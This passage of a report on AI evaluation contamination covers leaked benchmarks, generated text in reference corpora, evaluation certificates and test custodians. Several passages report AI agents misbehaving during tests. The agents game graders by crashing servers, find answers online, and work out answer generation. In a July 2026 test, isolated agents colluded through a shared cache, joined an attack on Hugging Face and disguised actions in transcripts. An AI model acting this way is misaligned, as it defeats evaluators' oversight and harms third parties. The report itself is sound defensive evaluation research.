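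Xu and colleagues also propose a correction. They question the model to estimate its exposure to each kind of text, combine the results into a risk factor between 0 and 1, and multiply the score by one minus that factor. For InstructLM with leaked reviews and answers, the factor is 0.55, which lowers its score from 94.9% to 42.5%, still 13 points above the score before the leak. The researchers report an average error within 4% across their three benchmarks. But where they suspected that a model was contaminated from the start, they compared its adjusted score with another adjusted score, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the correction recovers the model's true ability. They acknowledge that the adjusted score is not what the model would achieve without leakage.

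### Generated text in a reference corpus

The equivalent experiment for generated text would be simple. A researcher would replace 1%, 5% and 20% of a corpus known to be human-written with generated text, repeating the evaluation each time. There seem to be few, if any, published experiments of this kind on similarity scores, detector calibration or human baselines.

Researchers tend to assume that their old text is clean enough. The detector for contaminated training data in *SynthSentry* (2026) needs a modest sample of text from before generative models were widespread. Visokay and colleagues adjust for false positives separately by detector, language, text length, type of domain and how well connected a site is. These divisions make the correction more accurate if the old pages it relies on are human-written, but a few generated pages could distort it in a small group.

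There is more evidence about training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering the training data seems to stop mattering with enough computation, though it probably still helps when computation is scarce. This is only indirect evidence about generated text, because the data came from before 2023 and probably contained little of it. Developers also add generated text to training data on purpose, since the right mixture can speed up learning.

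A mixed corpus can train a good model and still be a poor standard of comparison. Developers judge a trained model against something else, such as a benchmark, but a reference corpus is itself the standard, so any error in it carries into the result. Adding pages with the same share of generated text only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. If the reference were filtered web text, an estimated 31.1% of which is generated, a model that writes like the generated part would seem almost a third closer to human writing than it is.

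Generated text in the reference corpus can also change which of two models looks more human. Suppose people use each of two phrases twice per thousand sentences. Model A uses the first phrase 12 times and model B uses the second 11 times, but both otherwise match people. If distance from human writing is the sum of these differences, A's distance is 10 and B's is 9. If A wrote 10% of the reference corpus, the first phrase appears there three times per thousand sentences. A's distance falls to 9, and B's rises to 10 because B now seems to underuse the first phrase. Any share above 5% reverses the ranking. In a corpus of recent web text, this error would favor the models that people use most.

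### When a small amount matters

Small amounts of contamination matter most for close rankings and rare events. If 1% of test items leak to a model that would otherwise solve 60% of them, its score can rise by at most 0.4 points, which could reverse a 0.3-point lead but not a 10-point one. If 1% of a reference corpus is machine-generated, and a phrase occurs once per million words in human text and 100 times per million in generated text, its measured rate is 1.99 per million, almost double the true rate. For a common word that occurs 50,000 times per million in human text and 45,000 in generated text, the error is only 0.1%. Contamination can distort a detector's measured false-positive rate as much as it does the rare phrase's rate, because good detectors rarely flag human text.

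An evaluator can also use the size of a model's lead to calculate how many items must have leaked to explain it. If only the leading model saw the leaked items, and it would otherwise solve 60% of them, leakage can account for a 2-point lead only if at least 5% of the items leaked. This calculation helps when items leak one at a time, such as through forum posts. When a whole benchmark file gets into the training data, the leaked share is 100%, and the evaluator needs a fresh test to find out how much of the score came from leakage.

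## What can a certificate vouch for?

Every way of keeping evaluation text clean leaves outsiders trusting someone or something. With an archive they trust whoever recorded the date, with a detector its error rates, and with a sealed test the people who hold it. A certificate is useful only if it is clear which of four claims it makes:

1. The text existed by a certain date.
2. A person wrote it.
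3. A particular model did not train on it.
4. That model did not obtain the answers during the test.

Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. A diary from 1995 that someone put online in 2010 meets the first two claims but probably fails the third. If a chatbot wrote a problem last week and the problem's owner has kept it sealed, the problem fails the second claim but can meet the third.

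The first two claims are about the text alone, so if they are true today they will stay true. Outsiders can check a date against an archive or a hash lodged at the time. They have to rely on the writer, a witness, or a date from before chatbots to check authorship. The third claim is about one text and one model, so someone has to make it again for every new model. Usually only the developer can search the training data, and outsiders' tests miss many leaks. The fourth claim is about a single run of a test, and only the people who ran the test can make that claim.

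### Five routes to an answer

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides the last two claims further. It lists five ways a model can answer correctly without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

| Route | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, even if reworded or translated | A public benchmark in a web crawl | Keep the items private |
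| Derivative | The documents behind the item | A private genetics test based on published case reports | Write items that require combining several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | A request to predict which gene causes a disease, after its discovery | Ask about matters still unresolved at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | A familiar pattern | A new word problem built like thousands of old ones | Change names and numbers, and compare scores |
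| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent that finds the fix in a project's later history | Isolate the model, read its logs and monitor the boundary |

Holding a test back keeps its items out of training sets, which closes the direct route but not the next three, because those don't require the model to have seen the items. In the genetics example, nobody outside the project has read the questions, but the model may have been trained on the case report that contains the answer.

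The distributional route differs from the others because the model practices on similar problems and no answer leaks. People also learn by practicing on similar problems, so whether this counts against a score depends on what the score is meant to show. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of harmless changes, such as new names and numbers, before the test and reporting the score with and without them.

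Holding a test back helps a little with the acquired route, because an agent can't find answers online that nobody has posted. But the answers may be in the test environment, or the agent may work them out in a way the test's makers didn't intend. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI worked out within hours how the test generated its answers, which they could do from its published code.

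### Why each run needs its own record

The first four routes depend on a model's training data, which is fixed once training ends. The fifth depends on what the model could access and what it did during a particular run. A benchmark's makers can't rule out this fifth route in advance, because they don't know whether a later evaluator will leave the model connected to the internet.

This has already caused confusion. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described how the center had used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating. During this work, CAISI noticed that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline too.

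Models rarely succeeded by finding the solution. They did so in at least 0.1% of logs for SWE-bench Verified and at least 0.3% for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A different kind of cheating, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming, was more common on CVE-Bench, where models are supposed to exploit a specific security flaw. In at least 4.8% of logs, they got credit by crashing the server instead. No answer leaked in those runs, so an evaluator could truthfully make the fourth claim about them even though the scores were wrong.

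Logs are usually good evidence of what a model looked up, but a model that breaks out of its test environment may also tamper with them. This happened in the July 2026 test at OpenAI, which Angulo and colleagues describe. Agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages through a shared software cache, and many of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Outside investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained actions that the agents had deliberately disguised. The disguises they found were small in scale and easy to spot, but a fully successful one would leave no trace in the transcript. Evaluators therefore also need evidence from outside the test environment, such as a record of network traffic.

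### What outsiders can tell from published reports

Angulo and colleagues tested whether outsiders can tell from published documents which routes an evaluator has dealt with. They chose 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their new models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluations. Two coders from outside the design team, working separately with the same manual, judged whether each document fully reported, partly reported or left out eight things about its first capability score. Five were controls for the five routes, and the other three were scores for subgroups, the software and number of attempts the model was given, and whether others could generate fresh items.

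None of the 38 documents that remained after exclusions covered all five routes. Two fully reported controls for the direct route, none for the derivative route, and three each for the temporal and distributional routes. In 21 documents, the model could reach outside information during the test, and only one of these fully reported a control for this. None of the system cards fully reported anything on the list. This doesn't show that the scores were inflated, since a system card covers dozens of tests and has little room for each.

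The coders also disagreed a lot. The researchers measured their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 29 documents coded after a pilot, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. Pooling all the judgments raises kappa from about 0.21 to 0.46 only because it lowers the agreement expected by chance from 0.693 to 0.554. Observed agreement is 0.759 either way.

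Some of the low values exaggerate the problem. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that kappa falls when one answer dominates. If one coder marks a control as absent in all 29 documents and the other does so in 23, they agree 79% of the time. Chance would also produce 79% agreement, so kappa is 0. The derivative route had the same agreement and kappa because hardly any document mentioned it.

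That doesn't explain the results for the acquired route, where the coders agreed only 55% of the time. A second measure, less affected by a dominant answer, was also low. Of the 18 disagreements that remained after the researchers clarified the rule, ten were about whether the route applied to the test at all.

If auditors had to give a pass or fail for the acquired route by reading reports like these, the result would often depend on the auditor, and a developer could shop around for a lenient one. Agreement tends to be better on narrow questions of fact. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a person and an automated coder reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether 30 papers' evaluators had repeated their tests, and 1.00 on whether they had named the scorer. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports 0.85 overall, but only 0.58 when coders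 had to decide whether a benchmark measured something or touched on it incidentally. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two coders agreed on 77% of 117 judgments but on only four of nine entries about known incidents.

A certificate should therefore list facts, such as "network access off," and leave the verdict to the reader. The people who ran a test can fill in this list more reliably than the coders could, because they know what software they used and don't have to infer it. They still have to decide whether the model had any way to reach outside information. Angulo and colleagues have since written stricter rules for that decision, but nobody has tested them yet.

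### A certificate from a sample

For the second claim, an evaluator can check a random sample and report an upper limit for the whole corpus. Suppose the evaluator picks 300 documents at random, checks each one and finds no generated text. If a share *c* of the corpus is generated and the check never misses, the chance of this result is (1 − *c*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the share at which that chance falls to 5%:

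(1 − *c*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *c* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If the check catches only 90% of generated documents, the limit is 0.99%/0.9, or about 1.1%. A quick estimate of the limit is 3 divided by the product of the number of documents and the share of generated documents that the check catches.

In a corpus of a million documents, a 1% limit on generated documents still allows 10,000 of them. That limit is low enough for comparing common features of style, but measuring a good detector's false-positive rate would take a limit of perhaps 0.01% and a sample of about 30,000 documents.

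The calculation assumes that every document had the same chance of selection. Suppose the evaluator instead picks 30 equally large websites at random and checks ten pages from each. If every site is either entirely human-written or entirely machine-generated, the sample is effectively 30 sites, and the limit is about 9.5%.

The certificate also assumes that the evaluator drew only one sample or reported them all. If 1% of the corpus is machine-generated and the check is perfect, a sample of 300 will come out clean about 5% of the time. An evaluator who drew 20 such samples and reported only the best would have a 63% chance of getting at least one clean one.

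The assumption about the catch rate is the hardest to meet, because the rate has to hold for the generated text that is actually in the corpus. If the evaluator has already filtered the corpus with a detector, running it again on the sample proves nothing, because it will miss the same documents. The evaluator needs different evidence, such as drafts, keystroke records or interviews with the authors, or at least a detector that makes different mistakes.

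False positives can also spoil the result. A detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of 300 human-written documents. The evaluator should decide how to investigate a flag before running the check. If one of the 300 turns out to be machine-generated, the upper limit for a perfect check rises to about 1.6%.

### What to put in the record

These assumptions are easier to judge if the evaluator writes down how each result came about. Here is what a record might contain for an invented test, based on 2,000 commissioned reports:

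| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 80 paid writers, in a supervised room without phones, March 2026 |
| Custody | Held by one institute; three named staff have access; the institute logs every copy |
| Existence bound | April 2, 2026, from a hash lodged with two timestamping services |
| Detector and version | Pangram 4.1 at its default threshold; no flags in 300 randomly chosen reports |
| Control samples | No flags in 500 human reports from 2015; 291 of 300 generated reports caught |
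| Queries made | All items sent to two models through paid APIs in May 2026; providers' data terms attached |
| Training | Ruled out for models released before March 2026; unknown for later ones |
| Test run | Network off and logs reviewed, but no outside monitoring; acquired answers therefore unknown |

The control samples serve the same purpose as a laboratory's blanks and calibration sources. They show that the detector doesn't flag human text but does flag generated text of the same kind. In this example it caught 97% of the generated text, so the upper limit is about 1.02%.

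The list of queries matters because every test of a closed model sends the items to its developer. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces. Without the list, a custodian can't honestly say that no model has processed an item.

Angulo and colleagues' form also accepts "unknown" as an entry, with a reason: nobody outside the developer could find out, nobody checked, or someone knows but won't say. If a form offered only yes and no, an honest evaluator would often have to guess. In one of their sample records, the evaluator had turned off the network and reviewed the logs but had no evidence from outside the test environment, so under their rules the entry for acquired answers is "unknown."

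NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first joint guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, also tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider and settings. Logs allow people to recheck old results when they learn of a new problem. After users discovered that agents could read a project's later history in SWE-bench, they checked the public logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. For a sealed test, CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of the tasks.

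A record like this makes a missing check easy to see but can't reveal a false entry, so its accuracy still depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in.

### Choosing a custodian

Developers are the natural source for the third claim because they can search their own training data, but they are a poor choice to hold the test because they gain from a high score. They also decide who else may examine their models and in what form. An outsider working inside the company could check the training data more directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to admitting independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators become less independent if the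 developer has too much control over their access, notes or records.

Independent institutes have less to gain from a high score, but many depend on developers for access or money. OpenAI's ownership of most FrontierMath problems shows how such dependence can undermine trust even when nobody has proved misuse. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating those who pay from those who evaluate. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a developer can't improve its result by withholding information. A law California passed in September 2026 lets the state officially recognize independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

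Public bodies have the weakest financial ties to developers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's AI Safety Institute, describes impartial third parties, including government institutes, as well suited to withholding test data. It argues for withholding a large part of each test, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training data. How much to withhold is still debated.

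The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to do this. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a program, launched in July 2026, in which outsiders submit private datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests itself, so no developer sees the items. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. But participation is voluntary, and the program began with three tests (on quantum dots, genomics and video) and results from one model. Developers also have to hand over their models, which the leading companies seldom do. NIST ran into another problem when it tested software for finding hidden flaws in AI models, as part of an earlier program by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. According to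 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), software that runs on withheld data has to work without its programmers' supervision, which research code often can't do.

An independent institute that takes no money from developers is probably the best custodian available today for tests of leading language models. A public program like NIST's would be better once it covers language and the developers take part.

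A newer method could let a custodian test a closed model without revealing the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) used a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave issues a signed hash of the software it is running. Both sides check this hash, then send in the model and the questions, and only the results come out. In the pilot, an independent institute called AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had processed before. The encryption should slow the computation by less than 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

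Users of an enclave still have to trust that the chip's maker and the cloud provider won't work together against them. In the pilot they also had to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the software. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The setup therefore protected well against questions slipping into training data by accident, but less well against a developer determined to get them.
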